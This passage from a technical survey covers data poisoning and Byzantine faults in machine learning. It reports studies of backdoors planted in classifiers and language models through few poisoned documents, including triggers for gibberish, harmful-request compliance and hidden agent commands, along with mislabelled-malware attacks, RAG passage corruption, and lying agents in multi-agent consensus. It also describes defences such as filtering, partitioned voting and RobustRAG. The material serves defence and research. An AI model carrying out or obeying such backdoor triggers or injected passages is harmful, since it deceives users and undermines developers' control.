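| MNIST, linear support vector machine | 84.0 | 79.1 | 82.9 | 99.6 |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.8 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 83.0 | 78.0 | 82.0 | 98.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear support vector machine | 76.7 | 70.7 | 73.4 | 99.4 |
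| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.6 | 84.4 | 84.5 | 100 |

Random errors cost the two linear classifiers five to seven points of accuracy. The proof that random flips cancel out assumes that there is plenty of data and that one of the candidate rules is exactly right, and neither condition held here. The backdoor hardly affected accuracy on clean images in most cases, but the classifiers put almost every image with the white square into class 0. An operator who checked only accuracy on clean images would notice the random errors but miss the backdoor.

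Even with the fewest poisoned images, 400 or 5%, the backdoor had a success rate of at least 96.7%, so the experiment cannot show how few would have been enough. Khan and Abusaqer also used a single random seed, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

### Deceiving a trusted labeller

An attacker who cannot edit labels may still be able to fool the labeler. Developers of malware detectors often take their labels from antivirus programs, or from VirusTotal, a service that runs each uploaded file through more than 70 of them. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) exploit the fact that antivirus programs rely heavily on particular byte patterns known from earlier malware, whereas a learned detector weighs features of the whole file. Changing a few bytes can therefore reverse the antivirus verdict while leaving the features used by the learned detector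 almost unchanged.

The attacker picks a target file, makes many slightly different versions of it that all receive the wrong label, and submits them where dataset builders collect samples. A detector trained on them misclassifies the original file. This can make malware pass as harmless, or make a competitor's harmless program look malicious.

Yang and colleagues tested eight detectors on a collection of about 241,000 Windows files. They took labels from 13 antivirus programs and counted a file as harmless only if all 13 did. There were 60 targets, half of them malware:

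| False files per target | Share of training data per target | Targets misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 56% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 70% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 83% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 92% |

In the experiment in the last row, the training data contained the false files for all 60 targets at once, and together they made up 3.7% of it. The attack also worked on one target at a time. In separate tests with the WannaCry malware and with a component of the Kaspersky antivirus program, 100 false files were enough to fool all eight detectors. The poisoning lowered the detectors' average score on clean files by at most 0.15 percentage points.

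All 13 antivirus programs worked as designed, but a vote among them did not help because the attacker had altered each file to make all of them misclassify it. A majority vote works in the generals problem because loyal generals report the truth. The antivirus programs are comparable to loyal generals who are mistaken, and their mistakes are not independent.

Yang and colleagues put the false files into the training data themselves, so they did not test whether a dataset builder would collect them. They did submit 60 altered files to VirusTotal. Detections of the harmless files rose from none to 26 on average, well above the threshold of about ten that dataset builders commonly use to label a file malicious. Detections of the malware fell from 52 to 29, so it would still be labelled malicious.

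### About 250 documents, whatever the size of the dataset

Until 2025, researchers who poisoned the pretraining data of language models (the large text collections the models learn from first) usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, even 0.1% would be 260 million tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage matters.

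The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data and ran each combination with three random seeds, which produced 72 models.

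The documents trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text a lower probability. They considered an increase of 50 after the trigger a clear success. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

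The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the dataset for the largest. The attack worked equally well even though the share fell by a factor of more than 20. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes, after they had processed a similar number of poisoned documents.

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters from a saved copy. This time the target behaviour was switching from English to German after the trigger, and they varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more of them when a single training step contained many. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model has to take a certain number of successive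 steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

The same pattern held for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. They fitted this curve to the results, with f poisoned examples in a dataset of n:

success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^f)

By this formula, an 80% success rate requires about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The number is called "near-constant" because a hundredfold increase in data adds only about four. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit the same data.

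When GPT-3.5-turbo was fine-tuned to switch languages, dividing the learning rate by 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The figure of 250 documents is therefore specific to one behaviour and one way of training.

### Different counts for different behaviours

Experiments in 2026 support the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed was much larger than in earlier experiments. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs intended to train a model with 4 billion parameters to make hidden tool calls, meaning unrequested uses of other software. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a success rate of 90%, even when nearly half of the data were poisoned. Success became common at about 1,000 examples. Adding clean data did not protect the model, but the attacker still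 needed enough of it to keep the model from misbehaving when the trigger was absent, which would have made the attack easy to detect.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more complex behaviour by poisoning only the pretraining data. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The poisoned documents, which made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, trained the models to run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. One trigger was a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a company's name in a file path, which could appear in a user's own request.

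| Parameters | Success, name in a file path | Success, rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In these percentages, a request counts as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, this measure would give 93%. The measure is reasonable when an attacker can wait for one agent among many to make the mistake, but a score of 90% would not mean that the agent runs the command in nine out of ten attempts.

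Hu and colleagues then used fewer poisoned documents with the largest model and the rare trigger. With 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, the command appeared for only 1.4% of requests, compared with 20% in a run with 200 times as many documents. They trained only one model for each of the lower amounts, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the drop suggests that some behaviours require more than a few hundred poisoned documents.

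Adding clean data can strengthen an attack. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters that learned to answer in German when a prompt contained the name Michael. Training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone had no effect, and training on twenty times as many produced German in at most 4% of answers. When poisoned and clean examples were mixed in a dataset of 30,000, the rate peaked at 58.7%, with 30% of the examples poisoned. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training a model on that batch alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

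### Whether later training removes the backdoor

After pretraining, developers train a language model in several further stages, which an attacker who published documents on the web cannot control. Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Fine-tuning on 2,000 German questions with English answers almost eliminated it in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. With GPT-3.5-turbo, about 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But these examples trained the model directly against the planted behaviour, which a developer cannot do without knowing about the backdoor.

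Ordinary safety training can also deactivate a backdoor if it happens to cover the right situation. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) poisoned 90 of the 4,500 examples (2%) used to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The model then complied with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Later training on clean preference data, which shows a model which of two answers people prefer, deactivated the backdoor.

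The results for agents are worse. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean fine-tuning lowered a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 49% in a 3-billion-parameter model. Clean reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for completing tasks, then did not lower these rates further, and they ended at 44% and 55%. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the success rate with the file-path trigger was 92.0% after fine-tuning and 92.7% after preference training and reinforcement learning.

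In that study, the effects of poisoning survived clean training better in larger models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for a different kind of poison, which made models favour one brand over another without any trigger. After pretraining, a poisoned model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the promoted brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Clean fine-tuning reduced this difference to 2.6 points. For the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, it reduced the difference from 18.6 points to 7.4.

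Nobody has shown why the two trends differ. Clean training may have more opportunities to change a preference between well-known brands because that preference affects many ordinary answers, whereas clean data may never change the response to a rare trigger. The largest models in both studies are far smaller than commercial ones, so extrapolating either trend to commercial models is risky.

### Behaviour that never appears in the data

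*Indirect poisoning* defeats a search of the training data for suspicious instructions or known triggers, because the text it plants in the model appears nowhere in the dataset. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) developed it for language models in *Winter Soldier* so that dataset owners could prove that somebody had trained on their data.

The dataset's owner chooses a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens. The owner then searches for other texts whose gradients match the gradient of this pair as closely as possible in direction, and scatters them through the dataset. Training on these texts makes a model more likely to give the secret response to the secret prompt, even though the response never appears in the training data.

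Bouaziz and colleagues prepared the poisoned texts in advance with one model, then trained another from scratch with different initial weights. Their method therefore does not need the current model at every training step, unlike the gradient inversion attack on image classifiers. The models had between 135 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and the poison made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens.

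The test checks whether the tokens of the secret response are among the model's 20 most likely predictions. The vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens, so a model that had not seen the dataset would pass by chance about 0.04% of the time for each token. Over several tokens, the probability of a false positive fell below 1 in 10⁵⁵. This is extremely strong evidence that the model had trained on the dataset, but raising the secret tokens into the top 20 is a weaker effect than making the model write the secret response. Putting the secret directly into the data worked better but is easier to find. The dataset's owner must know the model's architecture and how it divides text into tokens. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether the secret survives later training.

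### Why the fraction stops mattering

Most of the guarantees for distributed training and for single datasets depend on the corrupted fraction, f/n or η. If the number of false documents stays at 250 while the dataset grows, that fraction approaches zero, and so does the maximum harm under the guarantees. The backdoor still worked at every size Souly and colleagues tested.

In the mail filter example, the adversary had to match every honest invoice with a false one. Now suppose the false messages contain a phrase that occurs in no honest message. If h honest examples contain the trigger, the share of false ones among all examples with the trigger is

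f / (f + h)

If a trigger is so rare that no honest document contains it, poisoned documents make up 100% of the training documents that do. Adding a billion more honest documents without the trigger would not change that share.

If people commonly use the trigger phrase, h grows with the dataset and the poisoned fraction matters again. Suppose one honest document in a million contains the phrase, and an attacker adds 250 false ones. The false documents make up 96% of those with the phrase in a dataset of 10 million, 20% in a dataset of a billion, and 2.4% in a dataset of 10 billion. An attack with a common trigger should get harder as datasets grow, but Souly and colleagues used only rare triggers. Hu and colleagues used a more ordinary trigger but did not vary the amount of poison for it.

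This argument explains why clean data do not correct the behaviour, but not why a model needs about 250 documents to learn it. It also assumes that clean data do not affect the model's response to the trigger, which is only approximately true, since clean training slowly weakens backdoors.

The guarantees about average error still hold. In a simple example, a model with one parameter, θ, has loss θ²/2 on clean data, and poison at rate ε pulls θ towards 1. Training on the mixture settles at θ = ε, so the loss on clean data rises by only ε²/2, or 0.00005 at a poison rate of 1%.

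Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that the harm grows with the square of the poison rate whenever the loss is smooth enough and training reaches its minimum. In their own pretraining runs with random poison, perplexity on clean text followed a power of the poison rate, but the exponent was not a whole number. They suggest that this happens because rare examples carry much of the information in the data. In a simplified model of such data, cutting the poison rate 100-fold reduces the harm about 22-fold in one case and 1,000-fold in another, depending on the amount of data per parameter. In both cases the harm disappears as the poison rate goes to zero.

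Souly and colleagues' poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter model scored within one percentage point of the clean one on eight standard tests. It therefore met the standard used in the proofs, which does not cover inputs with a trigger.

### What filters miss

Filtering is hard when an attack needs only a small, constant number of poisoned documents. If 250 documents are enough and 100 are too few, an attacker who publishes 2,500 succeeds unless the filter removes more than 90% of them, and the developer needs to remove 96% to get down to 100.

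Existing filters remove a large share, but they are not looking for poison. Graf and colleagues estimated what would happen to text posted in the comment sections of websites. They inserted it into saved copies of web pages, so no real site was affected, and ran the pages through a published set of filters:

- 3.4% of pages had a comment section.
- In 72% of those, the comment survived the conversion of the page to plain text.
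- Of the resulting documents, 5.5% passed the filters for formatting, language and quality.

Multiplied together, these give 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try to poison roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the final dataset. The filters removed 94.5% of the poisoned documents, but they also removed 92.8% of comparable pages with their original comments. They were applied to whole pages and barely distinguished between the two. Some developers also have a language model rewrite their training documents. Rewriting removed gibberish and other unnatural poison, but about two thirds of the false claims survived.

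Filters designed to detect poison did little better in the malware study. Yang and colleagues tried five, each of which removed the most suspicious 5% of files in every class. That was more files than the attacker had added, so a perfect filter would have stopped the attack, but these filters only reduced the share of targets misclassified from 92% to between 82% and 87%. The poisoned files were ordinary programs with one wrong label each, with nothing abnormal for the filters to detect.

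Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied models that predict a number, such as the wear on a machine. Their attacker balances increasing the model's error against keeping the false points inconspicuous. Inconspicuous points each do less damage, so the attacker needs more of them. Adding more may take little extra effort if the data come from many sensors of the same make with the same vulnerability.

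These attacks got past existing defences, even though the attacker did not know which defence was in use. Most of the defences also require the operator to specify what fraction of the data is false, which a real operator would not know. Some left the model less accurate than no defence, because they discarded useful genuine points. The paper's own filter does not need that fraction. It rejects points based on the uncertainty of the model's predictions, and it improved on earlier defences when there were many inconspicuous false points.

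### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi proposed a defence in 2020 that comes with a proof and does not have to recognise false data. *Deep partition aggregation* works as follows:

1. A fixed rule assigns each example to one of k parts, based only on the example itself.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
3. The models vote on every new input, and the most popular answer wins.

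Each added false example goes into one part of the training set, so it can corrupt only one model. If 600 of 1,000 models vote for one answer and 400 for another, an attacker has to change at least 100 votes to create a tie. Fewer than 100 false examples therefore cannot change the answer.

This guarantee depends on the number of false examples rather than their share of the training set, which fits the finding of a near-constant count. It also applies to every input, including one with a trigger, because f false examples can plant a backdoor in at most f of the models.

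Splitting the data this way leaves each model with only a small part of it. To withstand 100 false examples, the developer needs at least 201 parts, even if all the models would otherwise agree. In the malware study, each part would have contained about 840 training files instead of about 169,000. Withstanding 250 poisoned documents takes at least 501 parts. For the largest dataset in Souly and colleagues' experiments, that leaves about 520 million tokens for each model, far too few to train a 13-billion-parameter model properly.

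Yang and colleagues tested the defence with only five parts. A unanimous vote of five can withstand two false examples, but the attacker had added 100 for each target, or about 20 per part. The defence lowered the share of targets misclassified from 92% to 86% when labels came from 13 antivirus programs, and from 98% to 89% when they came from Microsoft Defender alone. The attack was far beyond what five parts can guarantee against, so these results do not contradict the proof. They do show that a low-compute version of the defence offers little protection in practice.

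### Recording where data came from

If false examples look like honest ones, a developer can still ask who supplied them. Graf and colleagues recommend separating user comments from the main text of a page and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Discarding every page with a comment section would remove 3.4% of the pages in their sample, and removing only the comments would lose less data. Either measure would keep poisoned comments out of the dataset, though an attacker could still publish poisoned pages directly.

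For malware detectors, Yang and colleagues recommend distinguishing public submissions from trusted collections, and running suspicious files in an isolated environment before accepting their labels. They also suggest limiting the number or weight of near-identical files, because the attack relies on many versions of the same file. They did not test these measures, but their results indicate that a limit would have to be strict, since the detectors still misclassified 56% of the targets when the training data contained only five false versions of each.

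## Experiments with false inputs to a running system

A model trained on clean data can still give wrong answers if it receives false information while it is running. A car may combine its own view of the road with reports from other cars, a search assistant may read ten web pages before it answers, and a group of language-model agents may settle a question by exchanging messages. In each case, n sources report on the same thing, and up to f of the reports may be false.

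This differs from the better-known *adversarial example*, in which an attacker slightly alters a single input, such as a photograph, to make a model misread it. A model with one input has nothing to compare it with, but when there are several sources, honest reports can outweigh the false ones, as honest workers can in distributed training. A single false report matters more here than in training, because it could make a car brake, while one false gradient does little harm over thousands of training rounds.

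### Faulty sensors

Averaging the readings of many sensors cancels most of their independent random errors, but a single false reading can move the average far from the true value. Suppose a tank is at 20.3 degrees, four working thermometers read 19.8, 20.1, 20.5 and 20.9, and a fifth reads 45. The average is 25.3, which is higher than all four working thermometers' readings.

The median of the five readings is 20.5, but the operator cannot tell from the median alone how far off it might be. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) describes a method that finds a range certain to contain the true value if at most f of n sensors are wrong. The method turns each reading into an interval wide enough to contain the true value if the sensor is working. The result runs from the smallest to the largest value that lies in at least n − f intervals. The true value must be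 in that range because at least n − f sensors are working, and their intervals all contain it.

If each thermometer is accurate to within 1 degree, the five intervals are 18.8–20.8, 19.1–21.1, 19.5–21.5, 19.9–21.9 and 44–46. With f = 1, a possible temperature must lie in at least four of them, so the result is 19.9–20.8. The interval 44–46 does not overlap this range, so the fifth thermometer must be faulty. If it reads 21.6 instead, its interval is 20.6–22.6 and the result widens to 19.9–21.1. The faulty thermometer's interval now overlaps the result, so the method can't identify it. The true temperature is within the result in both cases.

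A faulty sensor can also report an interval that is far too wide. Suppose two working sensors report 19–21 and 20.8–22.8, and a faulty one reports 0–100. Every value in either working sensor's interval lies in at least two of the three intervals, so the result is 19–22.8, almost twice as wide as each working sensor's interval. Adding a fourth sensor that reports 20–22 narrows the result to 20–22. Marzullo proves that if the program can recognise and reject intervals that are too wide, the number of faulty sensors, f, can be anything below n/2, where n is the total number of sensors. If it can't, f must be below n/3 for the result to be no wider than some working sensor's interval. Tolerating one fault then takes four sensors, as many as in the generals problem, even though no sensor sends different readings to different recipients.

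In a simulation with ten sensors, *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) found that Marzullo's method performed well as long as no more than a third of the sensors were faulty. A refined version of the method is part of the Network Time Protocol, which sets computer clocks over the internet.

The program that uses the result needs a rule for acting on a range. In one of Marzullo's examples, a program controlling a chemical reactor should open the relief valve if *any* pressure in the range exceeds the limit, but add a catalyst only if *every* pressure in the range is high enough. The method assumes that sensors fail independently. If one voltage spike disturbs three of the five thermometers, more than f of them are wrong and the guarantee no longer applies.

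### Cars that share what they detect

Connected cars can share laser-scanner data, so that one car learns of an obstacle that another can see. To save bandwidth, they usually send *features*, which are numbers that a neural network computes partway through processing a scan. The receiving car's network combines these with its own features to locate the objects around it. Marzullo's method doesn't carry over directly, because honest cars are supposed to report different things. A car that reports an object nobody else can see may be sending false data, or it may be the only one with a clear view.

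Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, measured the damage with five simulated cars, two of which sent features designed to mislead. They used average precision, a score that falls when the system misses objects or reports ones that don't exist. With one common way of combining features, the scores were:

| Condition | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Five honest cars | 80.7 |
| One car alone | 56.4 |
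| Two liars, no defence | 10.7 to 17.0 |
| Two liars, with the paper's defence | 68.8 to 71.9 |

The ranges cover three methods of attack. Without a defence, the two attackers made sharing much worse than not sharing. A car can always ignore the others and score 56.4, so a defence is only useful if it scores higher than that.

Most defences compare the other cars' reports with what the car itself detects. Yu and colleagues object that an attacker could also mislead the car's own scanner, for example with a laser. They use the previous moment as the reference instead, because the objects around a car change little between one scan and the next. In their tests, the similarity between consecutive results was about 0.8 without an attack and rarely above 0.3 with one. When the similarity drops, the car does the following:

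1. It divides all the cars, itself included, into two groups.
2. It computes a separate result from each group's features and compares both with the last trustworthy result.
3. It records a point in favour of every car in a group whose result matches.
4. It repeats this with new groups and excludes the cars that never gain a point.

With five cars, the method identified every liar within about two to four scans on average. When two of the five were lying, it also excluded an honest car in 6% of cases. Larger groups took much longer, up to 500 scans for 20 cars. The method assumes that the first result is correct and that the same cars lie throughout. An attacker who moved a false object slightly in each scan might also keep consecutive results similar enough to pass.

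A defence that stops one attacker can fail against two. In *GLST*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three defences in simulated traffic against an attack that keeps false features close to genuine ones. The attackers knew the whole model but did not coordinate. Average precision without an attack was 91.

| Defence | 1 liar | 2 liars | 3 liars | 4 liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 22 | 17 | 9 |
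| LUCIA | 85 | 25 | 13 | 11 |
| ROBOSAC | 49 | 75 | 66 | 50 |
| GLST | 82 | 79 | 67 | 67 |

LUCIA weights each car by how close its features are to those of the other cars. A single car sending false data stands out, but two such cars can resemble each other and so raise each other's weight. When two cars sent false data, LUCIA gave them an average trust score of 0.62, against 0.68 for honest cars. Krum has the same weakness in training, where identical false vectors look like a consensus.

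ROBOSAC tries random subsets of cars until it finds one whose result agrees with the receiving car's own detections. GLST, the paper's own defence, combines three comparisons, one of which is with the receiving car's own features. The largest scenes contained seven cars, so four cars sending false data were always a majority, and no rule that treats all cars alike can guarantee anything against a majority. ROBOSAC and GLST could still work because the experiment assumed that the receiving car's own sensor data was uncorrupted. ROBOSAC did worse against one car sending false data than against two, which is hard to explain.

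Cruder attacks did more damage but were easier to notice. One reduced average precision to almost zero with only one participant sending false data, but it also made the car detect more than 300 nonexistent objects per scan, compared with about three for the subtler attack.

These experiments used simulated traffic. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) also used recordings from a research dataset, and its detector caught between 58% and 99% of attacks. According to the paper, the attacker must be a registered participant in the network, which rules out most outsiders. *SafeCoop* (2025) measured driving performance instead of detection and also found that cooperation helped, malicious messages did serious harm, and a defence recovered part of the loss.

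### Answers from several documents

In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a program searches a collection for passages relevant to a question and adds them to a language model's prompt. One false passage can determine the answer because the model processes all the passages together. It may contain a claim that the others are out of date, or instructions to ignore them.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, prevent this by keeping the passages apart. Their method, RobustRAG, has four steps:

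1. Divide the retrieved passages into groups, which may contain only one passage each.
2. Have the model answer the question separately from each group.
3. Extract the keywords from each answer and count how many answers contain each one.
4. Have the model write a final answer from the most frequent keywords, without showing it the passages again.

Suppose the question is which mountain is the highest, and one of ten passages falsely names Mount Fuji. If eight of the separate answers mention Everest and one contains nothing useful, "Everest" is counted eight times and "Fuji" once, however often the false passage repeats the name. Counting keywords also lets "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" count as the same answer.

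A second version combines the answers word by word. For each group of passages, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the program averages these probabilities across the groups. Each probability is between 0 and 1, so one group in ten can shift the average by at most 0.1, whereas a false gradient can shift an average of gradients by any amount.

Because each false passage has a limited effect, Xiang and colleagues can prove for some questions that no false passage would make the answer wrong. The share of questions with such a proof is the *certified accuracy*. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, and ordinary RAG answered 69%. RobustRAG's certified accuracy was 38%, while ordinary RAG had none. Xiang and colleagues mainly assumed one false passage among ten in these tests.

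There is no proof either way for the questions in the 33-point gap between 71% and 38%. In tests, the success rate of two known kinds of attack fell from over 90% to about 10%. A cleverer attack might do better, but with the same number of false passages it could not push accuracy on the test questions below 38%.

The guarantee depends on how many passages contain the answer, not on how many the search returns. If only two of ten passages are useful and three are false, even a careful human reader could not find the right answer from the passages alone. Processing passages separately also makes it harder to answer questions that need facts from two of them. Larger groups help, but one false passage then corrupts the answer from its whole group. If ten passages are paired, one false passage may make one of five answers false, instead of one of ten.

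RobustRAG also has to run the model once for every group. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids these repeated runs by choosing among the passages before passing any to the model. It turns each passage into an *embedding*, a vector that represents its meaning, and forms every combination of a fixed number of passages. It then finds the combination at the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of all combinations, and uses only the passages in that combination.

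This requires more than half of the combinations to be free of false passages. Ten passages form 45 pairs. If two passages are false, 28 pairs are clean, which is enough. If three are false, only 21 pairs are clean. With combinations of three passages, even two false passages are too many, because only 56 of the 120 combinations are clean. On MS MARCO, a set of search questions, the method answered 71% of questions correctly when 20% of the retrieved passages were false, and the attacker's chosen answer appeared 1% of the time.

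Tan and colleagues prove a limit on how far false passages can move the chosen embedding. This limit doesn't guarantee that the answer is right, because a passage that names the wrong mountain may have almost the same embedding as one that names the right one.

The system could also consider each document's reliability. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) uses the search engine's ranking, or another measure of reliability, to choose a set of documents that agree with one another. It too comes with a proof. Xiang and colleagues chose not to use rankings because attackers can manipulate them. The better approach depends on whether an attacker finds it easier to push one page to the top of the results or to place several lower down.

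### Language models that try to agree

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether groups of language models can reach agreement without a server to combine their answers. The groups had 4, 8 or 16 agents, all running on either Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, both open models.

Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, it sent the others a number and a short justification, read theirs, and voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if all honest agents then held the same number and one of them had started with it. No agent had any reason to prefer a particular number.

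Without traitors, an ordinary program could do this in one round by having everyone send their number and adopt the lowest. The language models succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs:

| Condition, no traitors present | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt mentions possible traitors | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt does not mention traitors | 75.4% |
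| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four traitors to a group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. A single traitor made the success rate collapse. In most failed runs the agents reached no decision within 50 rounds, and they rarely settled on an invalid number.

The traitor could not have blocked the decision by voting against it, because six votes end the game in a group of nine and eight of the agents were honest. The traitors also had to send the same message to everyone, whereas the generals problem is difficult because traitors can send different messages to different generals. Honest programs using the lowest-number rule would still have agreed in one round, although a traitor could have chosen the number by sending 0.

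The experiment covers one family of fairly small models and one strategy for the traitors, with 25 runs per setting. The larger model did far better than the smaller one, so today's leading models may do better still.

### Discarding the worst neighbours

In classical algorithms for networks without a server, each participant discards up to f of the highest and up to f of the lowest numbers from its neighbours, then averages the rest with its own, as in a trimmed mean. Here f is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any participant may have. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, adapted this rule to written answers, which have no highest or lowest value.

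In their method, *self-anchored consensus*, each agent answers the question and then repeats these steps for several rounds:

1. It sends its answer to its neighbours.
2. It gives each neighbour's answer, and its own, a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the answer is to be correct.
3. Among the answers that score lower than its own, it discards up to f with the lowest scores.
4. It writes a new answer after reading the ones that remain.

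The network also needs enough connections that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with f + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. This ensures that discarding f neighbours never leaves an agent without input or splits the network into parts that can't influence each other. Seven agents that are all connected to each other meet the condition for f = 3, because the smaller of any two groups has at most three members, so each of them has at least four neighbours outside it.

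Under these conditions, an agent keeps only answers that it scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. These answers can still be wrong, because an agent that mistakes a wrong answer for a right one will keep it.

Lee and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one in which agents report how confident they are and the group favours confident answers. Most tests used seven agents, four of them running on a stronger model, two on a weaker one, and one a liar that sent wrong answers and claimed complete confidence. In the last row of the table, four agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and the other three lied. The table shows the stronger agents' accuracy before and after six rounds of discussion, with all agents connected:

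| Test | Self-reported confidence | Self-anchored consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 100 school mathematics problems | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| 30 common-sense questions | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| MATH-500 | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25, competition mathematics, three liars | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

A single lying agent ruined the earlier method because the method relied on a number that the agent could choose freely. Self-anchored consensus prevented most of this damage, but in four of the five tests the stronger agents finished slightly less accurate than they were before the discussion. The weaker agents became more accurate in every test that included them, for example rising from 42% to 55% on MATH-500.

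The comparison favours the new method, because false confidence works only against the old one. An agent that wrote persuasive wrong answers to get high scores would be a harder test. The new method also needs a lot of computation. With seven agents and six rounds, it runs a language model 91 times to answer one question.

### Honest agents that make mistakes

Proofs about Byzantine agreement assume that honest participants follow the algorithm exactly. Loyal lieutenants, for example, must pass on orders unchanged and count the majority correctly. A language model with the same instructions may miscount, change its answer after reading a well-written argument, or fail to vote. Chu (2026) points out in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that the classical theory assumes deterministic behaviour that others can verify, whereas a language model's output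 varies and its reasoning is opaque.

One can still apply the theory by counting every mistaken agent as Byzantine. Lee and colleagues count their two weaker agents this way, so they set f to 3 although only one agent is a liar. The number of faults then varies from one question to the next. Ten participants without a trusted server can withstand three faults. If one of the ten is a traitor and each of the nine honest agents has an independent 10% chance of making a mistake, there is about a 5% chance of more than three faults. With 100 agents, ten of them traitors, and the same error rate, the chance of exceeding the limit of 33 is below one in 100,000.

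Another option is to let ordinary software pass on the messages, count the votes and decide when to stop, while the language models only supply answers. The proofs that honest machines reach agreement would then apply, but whether the agreed answer is correct would still depend on how many of the models are wrong at once.

### Copies of one model

The calculation with 100 agents depends on their mistakes being independent, which is unlikely if they all run on the same model. Copies have the same parameters, so they share the same false beliefs and weaknesses. If all 90 honest agents fail on the same 10% of questions, the chance of exceeding the limit is 10%, and adding more copies does not reduce it.

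Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so copies of the same model can still give different answers. A majority vote removes some of this randomness, but it can't remove an error that the model tends to make. If a model gives the same answer to a question 80% of the time, a majority of nine copies will give that answer about 98% of the time, whether it is right or wrong.

An attacker can exploit this similarity by planting a backdoor during training. Every copy then contains the backdoor, so a trigger in a shared document could activate all of them at once and raise f from zero to n. RobustRAG has the same limitation because it normally uses one model for all the separate answers. Its proof covers false passages but not a flaw in the model that reads them.

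A harmful message that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others. Chu describes an experiment in which researchers gave one agent a manipulated image that disabled its safety training, and the effect spread to more than a million other agents through their normal messages. The number of compromised agents can therefore grow while the system is running, whereas the classical bounds assume a fixed limit on it.

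Chu recommends building groups of models from different families, since an attack on one may not work on another. This helps less when the models are similar, and many developers train on much of the same web text. It also helps less against an attacker who can test an attack on every model in the group. In the malware study, the attacker found altered files that misled all 13 antivirus programs, even though they were different products.

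## Faults and poisoning observed in deployed systems

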